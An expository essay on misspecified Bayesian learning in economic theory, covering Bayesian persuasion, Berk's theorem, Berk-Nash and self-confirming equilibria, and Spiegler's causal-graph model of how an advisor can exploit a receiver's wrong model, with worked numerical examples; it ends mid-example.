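# Exploiting people who learn from experience with a wrong model

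## The setting of an advisor, a receiver and a wrong model

Economists and statisticians call it misspecified learning when a person learns from experience but considers only a set of explanations that leaves out the true one. Such a person can weigh every piece of evidence correctly for decades and still become certain of something false. If her evidence comes from someone who gains from her mistake, he has a reason to keep it going. Economic theorists have reached quite different conclusions about whether he can do so forever.

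Suppose an investor follows a financial adviser for twenty years. Each month he names a fund, she buys it, and at the end of the month she sees whether it rose. She is certain from the start that a fund picked without skill rises in 50% of months, and she wants to learn how much his skill adds to that. In fact, funds of every kind rise in 60% of months because the whole market is climbing, and the adviser names whichever fund pays him the largest commission. Since his picks also rise in 60% of months, she concludes that his skill adds ten percentage points. She grows surer of this each year and keeps paying the commission. Even a complete record of the funds he never named would not correct her. She would be surprised that those funds also rose in 60% of months, but this would be equally surprising whether or not he had skill, so it would not change her estimate of his skill.

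*Economic Implications of False Causal Attribution* (Spiegler, 2017) collects cases of this kind from dieting, markets and public policy, in which people value worthless actions because they draw false causal inferences from data.

The *advisor* (most papers call him the sender) is the long-lived party who chooses what the *receiver* sees. The receiver makes the decisions and learns from reports and results. The *state* of the world is what she needs to know but doesn't, for instance whether the advisor is skilled. Her *prior* is the probability she gives to each state before any report arrives. A *signal* is whatever she then observes, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives to each state afterwards, using Bayes' rule. The *information structure* is the rule that fixes how likely each signal is in each state.

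### What an advisor can do to a receiver who understands him

The usual benchmark is a single encounter with a receiver whose model is correct. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates it with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the facts, and the judge wants the just verdict. Both start from a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts once her probability reaches 0.5. The law requires the prosecutor to report all his findings honestly, but he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness. The judge knows what he has chosen and why.

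With no investigation she always acquits. With one that settles the matter she convicts in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor does best in between, with an investigation that always returns "guilty" for a guilty defendant and returns "guilty" for an innocent one with probability 3/7. When the judge hears "guilty", Bayes' rule gives her a posterior of

$$\frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 3/7} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5,$$

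which is just enough, and she hears "guilty" with probability 0.6. So she convicts 60 percent of defendants while knowing that 70 percent of them are innocent.

Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, illustrate this by sorting ten defendants, three of them guilty, into two bins. An investigation that reveals who is guilty puts those three in the "convict" bin and the rest in the "acquit" bin. The prosecutor then moves innocent defendants into the "convict" bin one at a time. The judge convicts everyone in that bin as long as at least half of them are guilty, so the prosecutor can move three.

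He cannot move a fourth innocent defendant, because only three defendants are guilty and a bin that must be at least half guilty can hold at most six people. More generally, the judge's posterior, averaged over the signals she may receive, must equal her prior. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. This holds because the probability of a signal times the probability of guilt given that signal is the probability of both together, and summing over all the signals gives the prior probability of guilt. Liang explains the intuition by asking why, if you expect more information to change your mind, you have not changed it already. Kamenica and Gentzkow call the condition Bayes plausibility, and they showed that Bayesian rationality puts no other restriction on how an advisor may spread a receiver's posteriors.

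The judge is no worse off than she would be without the prosecutor. If she ignored him and acquitted everybody, she would be right about seven defendants in ten. With his investigation, she is right about the four she acquits and three of the six she convicts, which is also seven. The prosecutor gets all the benefit of the information.

That comfort depends on two assumptions. One is that the advisor reports everything the investigation finds. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study an advisor who can run further experiments in private and disclose only the outcomes he likes. They find that he cannot reach the benchmark payoff in any equilibrium if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments he can run and if selective disclosure could profit him. In that case the possibility of cheating hurts the advisor, because the receiver knows about it and discounts what he shows her.

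The other assumption is that the receiver knows the information structure. Suppose the judge believes in the 3/7 investigation, but the real one returns "guilty" for every defendant. She still takes each "guilty" to mean a probability of 0.5, so she convicts all ten. She is right three times in ten, far worse than if she had ignored the investigation. Her posterior is 0.5 every time although her prior was 0.3, so the averaging rule has failed. She expects her posteriors to average out to her prior, but they are guaranteed to do so only when her expectations about the signals are correct.

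In a single trial she has no way to notice. Over a hundred trials she would hear "guilty" a hundred times where she expected about sixty. Whether this corrects her mistake depends on what else she is willing to believe.

### Learning when the truth is not among the candidates

To say what repeated experience does to a receiver with a wrong model, one needs a measure of how wrong each of her explanations is. Suppose that observations come independently from a true distribution Q, and that she considers a set of candidate distributions, one Q<sub>θ</sub> for each value of a parameter θ. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) of a candidate from the truth is

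$$KL(Q \,\|\, Q_\theta) = E_Q\!\left[\log \frac{q(Y)}{q_\theta(Y)}\right],$$

where q and q<sub>θ</sub> are the probabilities that the truth and the candidate attach to an observation Y, and E<sub>Q</sub> is the average over observations as they really occur. The divergence is zero if the two agree and positive otherwise. One can read it as the average speed, per observation, at which evidence piles up against the candidate when the truth is its rival.

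The divergences determine which of two candidates Bayesian updating favors in the long run. Each new observation multiplies the odds between the candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to it. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by the logarithm of that ratio, and by the law of large numbers the average change approaches the difference between the two divergences. So the odds in favor of the candidate with the smaller divergence grow exponentially, at a rate equal to that difference, even if neither candidate is true.

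Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that as observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth, the *best fit*. The receiver therefore learns the truth if it is among the candidates, because its divergence is zero, and otherwise becomes just as certain of the best-fitting falsehood. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this result to models with infinitely many parameters, so considering a very large number of explanations does not by itself protect her.

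*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo 2026) illustrates the theorem with a coin. The coin is fair, but the receiver considers only four probabilities of heads.

| Candidate probability of heads | Divergence from the fair coin |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 |

The candidate 0.6 has the smallest divergence, and her belief quickly settles there. If she starts with even odds between 0.6 and 0.3, the odds favor 0.6 by about 790 to 1 after 50 heads in 100 tosses, and by roughly 630,000 to 1 after 100 heads in 200 tosses.

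She is certain of an explanation that fits the data badly. After a thousand tosses she has seen about 500 heads, where a coin with probability 0.6 of heads should have given about 600, a shortfall of more than six standard deviations. A statistician who tested the explanation by itself would reject it, but Bayesian updating never does, because it can only shift probability among the four candidates, and the other three fit worse.

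The receiver's belief may never settle. This happens when the coin is fair and the only candidates for its probability of heads are 0.25 and 0.75, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies her odds in favour of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three, so the logarithm of the odds follows a random walk without drift. Such a walk reaches arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values and returns to its start infinitely often. Whatever her prior, she will therefore alternate forever between being nearly sure of 0.75 and nearly sure of 0.25. If she starts with even odds, five more heads than tails are enough to make her over 99 percent sure of 0.75. Berk had already shown by example that the posterior may never converge.

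An advisor could easily exploit this second receiver. If he hides one tail in twenty-five and she does not account for the hiding, the share of heads she sees rises from 50 to about 51 percent. The walk now has a drift, and she eventually becomes permanently certain of 0.75.

An exercise in Liang's notes shows that even a receiver who allows for an advisor's slant can go wrong. Three-quarters of the findings that reach a news source favour A in state A, and only a quarter do in state B. The source passes on every finding for A and turns a fixed share of the findings for B into reports for A. The reader knows this but is certain that the share is one half, so she expects 87.5 percent of reports to favour A if A is true and 62.5 percent if B is true. If B is true and the real share is 0.8, 85 percent of reports favour A. The divergence is about 0.003 from what she expects in state A and 0.124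 from what she expects in state B, so unlimited reading makes her certain of the wrong state. The break-even share is about 0.69. Below it she gets the state right despite her mistake about the source. At 0.6, 70 percent of reports favour A, which fits B better. Her wrong model therefore leads her to the wrong conclusion only when the source slants its reports enough to make the false state the better fit.

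### Why experience may fail to correct her

The investor with the commission-hungry adviser could be wrong for several reasons, and they call for different cures.

She may have too little data. Suppose, more favourably than before, that she allows for the possibility that any fund rises in six months out of ten. The divergence between a rate of 0.6 and a rate of 0.5 is still only about 0.02 a month, so it takes around 150 months, more than twelve years, before the odds typically reach 20 to 1 in favour of the true rate. But her data keep accumulating, so an advisor who relies on her ignorance can do so only for a limited time.

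She may never try the action that would teach her. If she buys only the funds the adviser names and never looks at the others, she does not find out that they rise as often. Her belief is wrong about the other funds but fits everything she sees, so more of the same experience will not correct it. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Esponda and Pouzo stress that it can happen even to a person whose set of explanations contains the truth. Buying funds at random would teach her, but at the pace just worked out it would take years.

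Or her model may exclude the truth, as it did when she was sure that unskilled picks rise half the time. Then she can misread the data even if she has all the data on every fund. If her choices also affect the data she gets, a steady state is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which her actions are optimal given her beliefs, and her beliefs fit the data those actions produce as well as her model allows. To correct the error, she would have to consider explanations outside her model, and Bayesian updating does not lead her to do that.

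### Three views of what the advisor can achieve

One view is that an advisor can exploit a wrong model indefinitely. Many economic models assume that people have *rational expectations*, meaning that they understand the statistical regularities around them, so their errors cancel out on average and nobody can fool them systematically. Spiegler's *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* instead assumes an agent who fits a mistaken causal graph to true long-run data. The graph's arrows show which variables she thinks cause which. For some graphs her forecasts are wrong even on average, and another party can exploit the errors. In the paper's leading example, a central bank raises output by keeping inflation above what people expect.

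Others hold that the advisor can distort what the receiver learns without relying on her mistakes, because he controls the evidence. Bird and Frug (2026), in *Keeping in the Dark with Hard Evidence*, study a decision-maker who gets all her data through an agent. His reports must consist of verifiable evidence and meet set standards. They ask when, and how far, he can still distort what she learns in the long run.

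The view that doubt disciplines the advisor lets receivers question their model, which the other two views do not. Spiegler's agent never asks whether her graph is right, and Esponda and Pouzo note that their framework also rules out such questions by assumption. In Ko's (2025) *Persuasion in the Long Run*, a long-lived sender faces a succession of suspicious receivers, who compare the information structure he claims to use with an alternative in which his signals carry no information. They may switch to the alternative based on the *Bayes factor*, the ratio of how likely the history is under the alternative to how likely it is under their current model. If receivers cannot infer the state from the action the sender wants, they never switch, and the one-shot optimum of the courtroom example stays optimal for him. If they can infer it, he may do better by telling them everything.

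## Why unlimited experience can leave a wrong belief in place

Suppose an advisor's recommendations succeed 70 percent of the time. The receiver's own judgement would succeed 80 percent of the time, but she believes it would do no better than a coin toss, so she always follows the advice. She doesn't form her own view first, so she never learns how often she would have been right. After ten thousand decisions she knows the advisor's success rate almost exactly, but nothing she has seen contradicts her belief about her own judgement, and she still misses about one success in every ten decisions.

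Like the investor who buys only the funds her adviser names, she is in a self-confirming equilibrium. Each action she takes is the best one given her beliefs. Those beliefs are correct about the results of the actions she takes, but can be wrong by any amount about the actions she never takes. Fudenberg and Levine developed the concept for games in 1993. Esponda and Pouzo connect it to the economist Frank Hahn's 1973 idea that people are in equilibrium when new data no longer lead them to revise their theories.

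A few trials would correct her, provided she gives the truth some chance. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that her own judgement succeeds half the time and a 10 percent chance that it succeeds 80 percent of the time. She will prefer her own judgement once she gives the higher rate a probability above two-thirds. Each success on her own multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.6, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4. If she succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, those odds rise from 1 to 9 to about 5 to 1, and she stops following the advice.

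She might sensibly decline to run those trials. By her own reckoning her judgement succeeds 53 percent of the time, so she expects to lose 0.17 successes per trial, or 3.4 over twenty. Even if the trials settled the matter for certain, she sees only a 10 percent chance that they would reveal a gain of one success in ten, so her expected gain is 0.01 successes per later decision. She would need about 340 later decisions to break even, so her choice depends heavily on how patient she is. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, point out that when a learner's model contains the truth and she has to learn about each option separately, the probability that she gets stuck with an inferior option goes to zero as she becomes perfectly patient.

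If she had been *certain* that her judgement succeeds half the time, no number of trials would have changed her belief. Her model would have given the true success rate a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule never raises a probability from zero.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, defined a steady state that covers both kinds of receiver. Write Q(·|a) for the true distribution of results after action a, and Q<sub>θ</sub>(·|a) for the distribution that candidate θ predicts. Suppose that in the long run the receiver takes action a in a share σ(a) of periods. The misfit of a candidate is the average of its KL divergences from the truth, weighted by how often she takes each action:

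$$K(\sigma,\theta) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\, KL\big(Q(\cdot|a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot|a)\big).$$

Call the candidates with the smallest misfit Θ(σ). The shares σ are a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief that meets two conditions:

1. Optimality: every action that she takes with positive frequency gives the highest expected payoff under that belief.
2. Best fit: the belief gives probability only to candidates in Θ(σ).

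The second condition requires only the belief that best fits her data among those her model allows, whereas a Nash equilibrium would require a correct belief. Her data depend on her actions, so the belief that fits best does too. In equilibrium, that belief leads her to take the same actions that produced the data.

The receiver who follows advice fits the definition. She never uses her own judgement, so its weight in the misfit is zero, and the candidates "50 percent" and "80 percent" both have a misfit of zero. Any mixture of them satisfies the second condition. If she kept using her own judgement in even one decision in a hundred, the misfit of "50 percent" would become positive while that of "80 percent" stayed at zero, so only the true candidate would satisfy the condition. This is why persistent trials always lead a receiver to the truth if her model contains it. If her model doesn't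 contain the truth, every candidate has a positive misfit once she tries enough actions. Trials then change the weights, which changes the false belief she settles on.

Esponda and Pouzo proved that every game of the kind they consider has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium, and that if behaviour settles down, it settles at one of them. The second result extends Berk's theorem to data that depend on the learner's own choices. If the long-run shares of her actions settle, her belief concentrates on the candidates that best fit the data those shares produce, and she would change her actions if they weren't optimal for that belief. But some equilibria are never the end of any learning process.

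### Trials that teach the wrong lesson

Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 paper also formalizes a story from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so feedback has no effect. The instructor doesn't allow for regression to the mean and thinks the second performance equals the first plus an effect of his feedback plus noise. Lying about a performance hurts his reputation, and bigger lies hurt it more.

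Suppose an instructor starts honestly, praising above-average performances and criticizing the rest. The students he praises start 0.80 standard deviations above the mean on average and then fall back to it, while those he criticizes start 0.80 below and recover. He therefore estimates that praise lowers performance by 0.80 and criticism raises it by 0.80, and he begins to criticize some good performances too. If each lie lowers his payoff by twice the performance's distance from the mean, he ends up criticizing about 81 percent of students, and he believes criticism adds 0.33 standard deviations and praise takes away 1.43.

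The instructor has already tried both praise and criticism on any number of students. Choosing between them by coin toss would help, because both groups would then start at the mean on average and he would estimate an effect of zero for each. But he believes that the change from the first performance to the second doesn't depend on the first, so he expects random assignment to be no more informative than what he already does.

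### A receiver who overrates herself

*Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018) studies people who overrate their own ability, are certain they are right about it, and learn about something else from their results. In one example, a team member overrates himself. The team's results disappoint him, so he concludes that his teammates are weak and takes over more of the work. Results get worse, and he blames his teammates even more.

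A simple variant with numbers shows where this ends. The receiver chooses an effort e and sees her output, which on average is

$$A + 10e - \frac{e^2}{2},$$

where A is her ability, 10 is the return to effort and e²/2 is the cost of effort. The best effort is 10, which gives A + 50. She knows the cost, but she doesn't know the return, which she calls φ, and she is certain that her ability is A + 16. She therefore explains her average output as A + 16 + φe − e²/2. Setting the two expressions equal gives the return she infers from a long spell at effort e:

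$$\varphi = 10 - \frac{16}{e}.$$

Given φ, her best effort is e = φ. Suppose she starts with the correct return and an effort of 10, stays at each effort until she knows the average output there, and then re-estimates from those new data.

| Effort | Average output she expects | Average output she gets | Return she infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A + 66 | A + 50 | 8.4 |
| 8.4 | A + 51.3 | A + 48.7 | 8.1 |
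| 8.1 | A + 48.8 | A + 48.2 | 8.02 |
| 8 | A + 48 | A + 48 | 8 |

At an effort of 8, she overrates her ability by 16 and underrates the return on each unit of effort by 2, so the two errors cancel and she predicts her average output exactly. She still loses 2 in every period compared with the best she could do. Heidhues and colleagues use the same simplification of long spells and fresh data to explain their result. If she pooled all her past data instead, each new observation would move her estimate in the same direction, but only part of the way.

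If someone had forced her to keep her effort at 10, she would have inferred a return of 8.4 and lost no output. Being free to change her effort as she learns makes both her belief and her output worse. Heidhues and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the best action rises with the unknown quantity and doesn't rise with ability, as long as the person starts at or above the best action.

Heidhues and colleagues show that, even with infinite data, a learner in this setting can subtract her predictions from her results and find exactly the pattern of random noise she expected. Her error would show only if something made her vary her effort. In the coin example of the previous section, by contrast, a receiver who settled on a 0.6 chance of heads could have seen from a simple count that something was wrong.

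Suppose someone makes her spend half her time at 8 and half at 10. She expects an average of A + 46 at the higher effort and gets A + 50. She could find the true return by subtracting her average output at 8 from her average at 10, because her ability cancels out. Output is 2 higher at an effort of 10 and the cost is 18 higher, so two more units of effort brought in 20, or 10 each. But she is certain about her ability, and if it were what she believes, a return of 10 would make her output 16 higher than it is at both efforts. The best fit within her model is a return of about 8.24. It overpredicts output at 8 by about 2 and underpredicts it at 10 by about 1.6, and she believes it more firmly with every period.

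An effort of 2 also solves e = 10 − 16/e, so it too is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, but learning moves her away from it. Each round of re-estimation shrinks her distance from the steady state to about a quarter near 8, but makes it about four times as large near 2. If she starts at 2.1, she goes to 2.4, 3.3, 5.1 and on up to 8. If she starts at 1.9, she goes to 1.6 and then infers a negative return, so she stops working. At zero effort, her output contains no information about the return to effort. She sees 16 less than she expects in every period, but no value of φ could explain a shortfall at zero effort, so her belief doesn't change. A trial at an effort of 1 would make her belief worse, since she would infer a return of −6.

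Heidhues and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the steady state with probability one, but they assume that there is only one steady state, so their theorem doesn't cover this variant. In their proof, the learner eventually rules out extreme values of the unknown quantity, which limits the actions she will take. That lets her rule out more values, and the process repeats until a single value remains.

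### How much a wrong model costs

In the effort example, the loss grows much faster than the error. She loses 2 per period if she overrates her ability by 16, and 8 if she overrates it by 24. Above 25 there is no steady state with positive effort, so she works less and less until she stops, and loses all 50 that her effort could have brought in. If she underrates her ability by 16, she settles at an effort of about 11.4 and loses only about 1. Her results are better than she expected, so she thinks the return is high and works too hard, but the extra effort lowers her output, which tempers her optimism. Heidhues and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a related model, where the loss from overconfidence can be any multiple of the error while the loss from underconfidence can't exceed it.

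They also found that higher stakes make the error worse. When a wrong action does more harm, acting on her false belief leaves the learner with results further below what she expected. In trying to explain the larger shortfall, she ends up further from the truth.

Some wrong models are harmless. Esponda and Pouzo compare two taxpayers who fail to see that the tax rate rises with income. If the tax is 0.002 times the square of income, income is effort plus luck, and effort x costs x²/200, the best effort is about 71. A taxpayer who believes that everybody pays a flat share of income learns her average rate, mistakes it for the rate on her next dollar, and works too hard, at about 83. A taxpayer who believes that everybody pays a fixed charge plus a constant rate learns the slope of the tax schedule around her own income. Her decision depends only on that slope, so she chooses 71, even though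 she is wrong about what richer and poorer people pay. Similarly, Heidhues and colleagues show that overconfidence does no harm if output depends on ability and the unknown quantity only through a single combination, such as the total ability of a team. An overconfident learner underrates her teammates by exactly enough to get the total right.

The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to the damage. Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter gives an example, based on work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, in which a tiny error is enough to ruin learning. A person succeeds with probability aθ + β, where a is her effort, θ is her talent and β is a base rate. Suppose her talent is 0.2 but she thinks it could be 0.4, and the base rate is 0.31 but she is sure it is 0.30. At full effort she succeeds 51 percent of the time. She would expect 50 percent if her talent were low and 70 percent if it were high,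 so the evidence strongly favours the truth. But she makes an effort only while she is unsure of her talent, so her effort falls as she becomes sure that it is low. At an effort of 0.04 she succeeds 31.8 percent of the time, and she would expect 30.8 percent with low talent and 31.6 percent with high talent. The evidence now favours high talent, so her belief moves away from the truth whenever it gets close. But if she is nearly certain that her talent is high, that belief sustains itself. Esponda and Pouzo report that with more than two possible levels of talent, beliefs converge to the highest one whatever the truth is, however small the error in the base rate.

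### Which steady states learning can reach

A model can have several steady states, as with efforts of 8 and 2. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out which of them a learner can end up in when she chooses among finitely many actions with finitely many possible outcomes. Most of their results hold however patient she is.

Fudenberg and colleagues first show that behaviour cannot settle at some equilibria. Several candidates may fit an action's results equally well, and the learner's belief then keeps swinging between them, like that of the receiver who tossed a fair coin and considered only 0.25 and 0.75. She will stay with the action only if it is optimal at both ends of the swing. They call an equilibrium *uniform* if, for each best-fitting prediction of the action's results, some belief that agrees with that prediction makes the action optimal. They prove that an action at which behaviour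 settles must be a uniform equilibrium.

In one of their examples, a seller's customers value the good at anything between 3 and 7, evenly spread. She can charge any whole-number price in that range, and she believes the values are spread evenly either between 0 and 8 or between 2 and 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The low range predicts three in eight and the high range five in eight, so they fit equally badly. The best price is 5 if the high range is right and 4 if the low one is. She therefore charges 5 until a run of poor sales convinces her of the low range, then switches to 4. At 4, three-quarters of customers buy, exactly as the high range predicts, so she goes back to 5. Charging 5 is the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, but she never settles on it.

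The second result is about *uniformly strict* equilibria, in which the action is the single best one for every belief over the best fits. For any probability below one, a learner who starts with a belief concentrated closely enough on those best fits will, with at least that probability, end up taking the action forever. Only uniformly strict equilibria have this property.

This does not carry over directly to the effort example, where she can choose any number. An estimate slightly off 2 leads her to choose an effort slightly off 2, and the gap widens. If she could choose only whole numbers, any estimated return between 1.5 and 2.5 would lead her to choose 2, and the data from that effort would give an estimate of exactly 2. The steady state at 2, which she was bound to leave when she could choose any number, would become uniformly strict, and she could stay there forever, losing 32 per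 period.

A learner who starts far from an equilibrium may never reach it, even if it is uniformly strict. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a central bank would do best to peg its currency, and pegging is a uniformly strict equilibrium. The bank thinks the chance of a speculative attack on a pegged currency is either 10 percent, which is correct, or 90 percent. If it starts out sure enough of 90 percent, it lets the currency float, learns nothing about attacks on a peg, and never switches.

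They found three settings in which every starting belief that rules out none of the candidates leaves some chance of ending up at a given equilibrium:

- The learner thinks that her actions don't affect the results, and the equilibrium is uniformly strict. For instance, a firm may not realize that its rival sees its output before choosing its own. It can end up producing too little forever, because it believes that the rival would produce just as much if it expanded.
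- She learns about each option separately and is patient enough. The equilibrium must be strict, meaning that its action is the single best one for some belief over the best fits, and the best fits must all agree about what the action will bring.
- Higher actions go with better results, and better results go with more optimistic candidates. This covers the highest and the lowest action, if they are uniform and strict equilibria.

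The third setting includes a trap in which a person chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2 on a task. The true chances of success are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10. She believes they are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, each shifted by her skill, which she thinks lies between −1/4 and 1/4. A success pays as much as the effort she put in, and each unit of effort costs half a unit. If she makes no effort, she succeeds one time in twelve, which exactly matches what she would expect with the lowest skill. She would then expect to succeed only five times in twelve at full effort, too few to cover the cost, so she keeps making no effort. If she makes full effort, she infers a high skill and carries on, earning 0.8 per period on average. If her starting belief rules out no level of skill, both outcomes have a positive probability, and early luck can decide which one she gets. Trying full effort for long enough would get her out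 of the trap, even though her model is wrong. How much a trial helps therefore depends on the kind of error in the model.

Patience doesn't make up for a wrong model, though. Suppose a learner can choose between an option that succeeds half the time and a familiar one that she knows succeeds 40 percent of the time. If she thinks the first succeeds either 25 or 75 percent of the time, her belief swings between the two while she uses it. Eventually she becomes sure enough of 25 percent to switch, and she never comes back because the familiar option teaches her nothing about the other. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this happens with probability one, however patient she is.

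### When behaviour never settles

If a problem has no uniform equilibrium, the learner keeps changing her actions forever. Nyarko gave an early example in 1991, which Esponda and Pouzo work through with numbers. A seller can charge 2 or 10. On average she sells 34 units at a price of 2, earning 68, and 2 units at a price of 10, earning 20. She believes sales fall in a straight line as the price rises. The true line starts at 42 units at a price of zero and falls by 4 for each unit of price, but she considers only starting points from 33 to 40 and slopes from 3 to 3.5.

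While she charges 2, her best-fitting line starts at 40 with a slope of 3. It predicts that she would sell 10 units at the high price and earn 100, so she switches. While she charges 10, she earns 20, but every best-fitting line predicts that she would earn between 53 and 60 at the low price, so she switches back. In the only equilibrium, she mixes the two prices, charging 10 in one period out of 36, and believes that both earn about 67. Esponda and Pouzo show that the share of periods with the high price converges to 1/36 with probability one, although the price never converges. She tries the high price infinitely often, each time expecting to sell about 6.7 units but selling 2 on average. These trials cost her about 1.3 per period on average.

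Patience can also prevent behaviour from settling. The chapter cites a 2017 result by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack in which forward-looking learners see a continual benefit in experimenting and keep switching where short-sighted learners would settle.

### What the theory leaves out

Esponda and Pouzo's chapter, dated January 2026, brings together three methods for working out where learning ends. The first follows actions. It covers only finitely many actions and results, and can't describe a learner who never settles. The second follows the long-run frequencies of actions. It handles such learners but becomes hard to solve when there are many actions or many unknowns. The third follows beliefs. It allows a continuous choice of action but often requires a finite list of candidate models. The three methods don't reduce to a single theorem, and an applied question usually needs a combination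 of them.

In all three, the learner never questions her model. Esponda and Pouzo think this is reasonable when a person doesn't know she has a bias, but point out that people often know their models are approximations. They describe two newer lines of research that start from this second point. One studies which wrong models survive over time, and the other studies how someone who suspects her model is wrong should make decisions.

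The theory also leaves out anyone who deliberately steers the learning, such as an advisor who knows the receiver's mistake and chooses what she sees. In most of these examples the truth is a fixed rule that turns actions into results. Even in games with several players, each responds to how the others behave on average and doesn't try to change what they learn. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that a player who knew how her opponents learn could try to manipulate them, and that the result need not be an equilibrium in the usual sense. They exclude this case because each player would then need beliefs about the others' models, about the others' beliefs about her model, and so on without end.

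## How an advisor can exploit a wrong model of the world

An advisor who steers a receiver's learning can exploit her mistake. Spiegler makes the strongest case that the advisor can do this forever, because Spiegler gives the receiver almost every other advantage. Her data are true and unlimited, nobody lies to her, and she measures every frequency she looks at without error. Her only mistake is about what causes what. For some such mistakes, her forecasts are wrong on average in the direction that suits the advisor.

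### Fitting a causal graph to true frequencies

The arrows in the receiver's causal graph R show what she thinks causes what, but not how strong each effect is or whether it is positive. She learns that from the data. For each variable, she looks up how often each of its values occurs given the values of its direct causes, and then she multiplies these frequencies together:

$$p_R(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_i p\big(x_i \mid x_{R(i)}\big).$$

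Here p stands for the true long-run frequencies and R(i) for the variables with an arrow into variable i. Every factor on the right is correct, but the product equals the true joint distribution only if the variables are independent wherever the missing arrows imply it.

Suppose an advisor sells projects to the receiver. A project pays 1 if it has both a capable manager (a) and a growing market (y), and 0 otherwise. Half the projects he offers have a capable manager and half have a growing market. The receiver sees whether the manager is capable and pays what she expects the project to return. She regards the manager and the market as two unrelated causes of the payoff z, so her graph is a → z ← y and her formula is p(a) p(y) p(z | a, y).

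If the manager is capable, she estimates a 50 percent chance that the market is growing and pays 0.50. If he isn't, she pays nothing, so her average price is 0.25 per project. But the advisor chooses which projects to offer, so he controls how often the two features go together. If they agree (a project has both or neither) in only 10 percent of projects, 5 percent have both, and she pays 0.25 on average for something worth 0.05. If they agree in 90 percent, 45 percent have both, and the advisor would profit by buying projects from her at her own valuation. He can change the correlation without changing her estimate, which depends on how often managers are capable, how often markets are growing and the rule that a project needs both.

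### Which graphs leave her open to this

Spiegler calls a graph *perfect* if, whenever two variables both have arrows into a third, an arrow also joins those two. He proved that when a receiver observes one variable and forecasts the others, her forecasts are right on average for every true distribution if and only if her graph is perfect. The project buyer's graph isn't perfect, because the manager and the market both have arrows into the payoff but no arrow joins them.

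The proof depends on the fact that data on two variables cannot show which causes the other. The products p(x) p(y | x) and p(y) p(x | y) are the same number, so a graph with the arrow from x to y fits exactly as well as one with the arrow from y to x. In a perfect graph, one can keep turning arrows round in this way, without changing the product, until any variable one likes has no causes. The formula then takes that variable's frequencies straight from the data. So a perfect graph gives every single variable its true overall frequencies, including the variable she observes, x<sub>0</sub>, and the one she forecasts, x<sub>i</sub>. Averaging her beliefs over what she observes gives

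$$\sum_{x_0} p(x_0)\,p_R(x_i \mid x_0) = \sum_{x_0} p_R(x_0)\,p_R(x_i \mid x_0) = p_R(x_i) = p(x_i).$$

The first equality holds because she has the right frequencies for x<sub>0</sub>, and the last because she has the right frequencies for x<sub>i</sub>. The middle equality is the averaging rule from the courtroom example, which always holds in her model.

If the graph isn't perfect, it contains two unlinked causes of a common effect, and she will always be wrong under some distribution. In Spiegler's construction, which is close to the project example, the two causes almost always agree, the effect hardly ever occurs unless both are present, and her average estimate is about a quarter when the truth is about a half.

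Knowing more can therefore make a buyer easier to fool. A buyer who has never thought about markets has the graph a → z, which is perfect. If the advisor keeps the two features apart, she learns that projects with capable managers pay off 10 percent of the time, pays 0.10 for them and loses nothing. A buyer who also knows that markets matter loses 0.20 per project. She would be safe if she added an arrow between manager and market.

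Being right on average gives a receiver only limited protection, though. If her model has no arrows, she always forecasts the same number, which is right on average but misses every pattern in the data. If an advisor's gain is linear in her forecast, as when she pays a price equal to it, only her average forecast matters to him. But if he earns a fee whenever her forecast passes some threshold, he could still profit from errors that average out to zero.

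### A central bank that surprises the public

In Spiegler's main application, the advisor is a central bank and the receiver is the public. The gap between output and its normal level equals inflation minus the public's forecast, plus a little noise. The bank can choose a safe policy, which keeps inflation at 0, or an expansionary one, which raises it to 1 with probability β. The public sees the policy before making its forecast. If the public had a correct model, it would forecast β after an expansionary policy, and output would be normal on average whatever the bank did.

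The public instead believes that policy and output separately cause inflation, and that policy doesn't affect output (policy → inflation ← output). To forecast inflation after an expansionary policy, it looks up how often inflation was high at each level of output under that policy. It then averages these frequencies, weighting each by how often that level of output occurs overall. These weights are wrong because they include output from periods when the bank chose the safe policy.

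Suppose that β is 0.4 and the bank expands half the time. The economy then settles into this pattern:

| Policy | Inflation | Output | Share of periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Expansionary | 0 | −0.2 | 30% |
| Expansionary | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |

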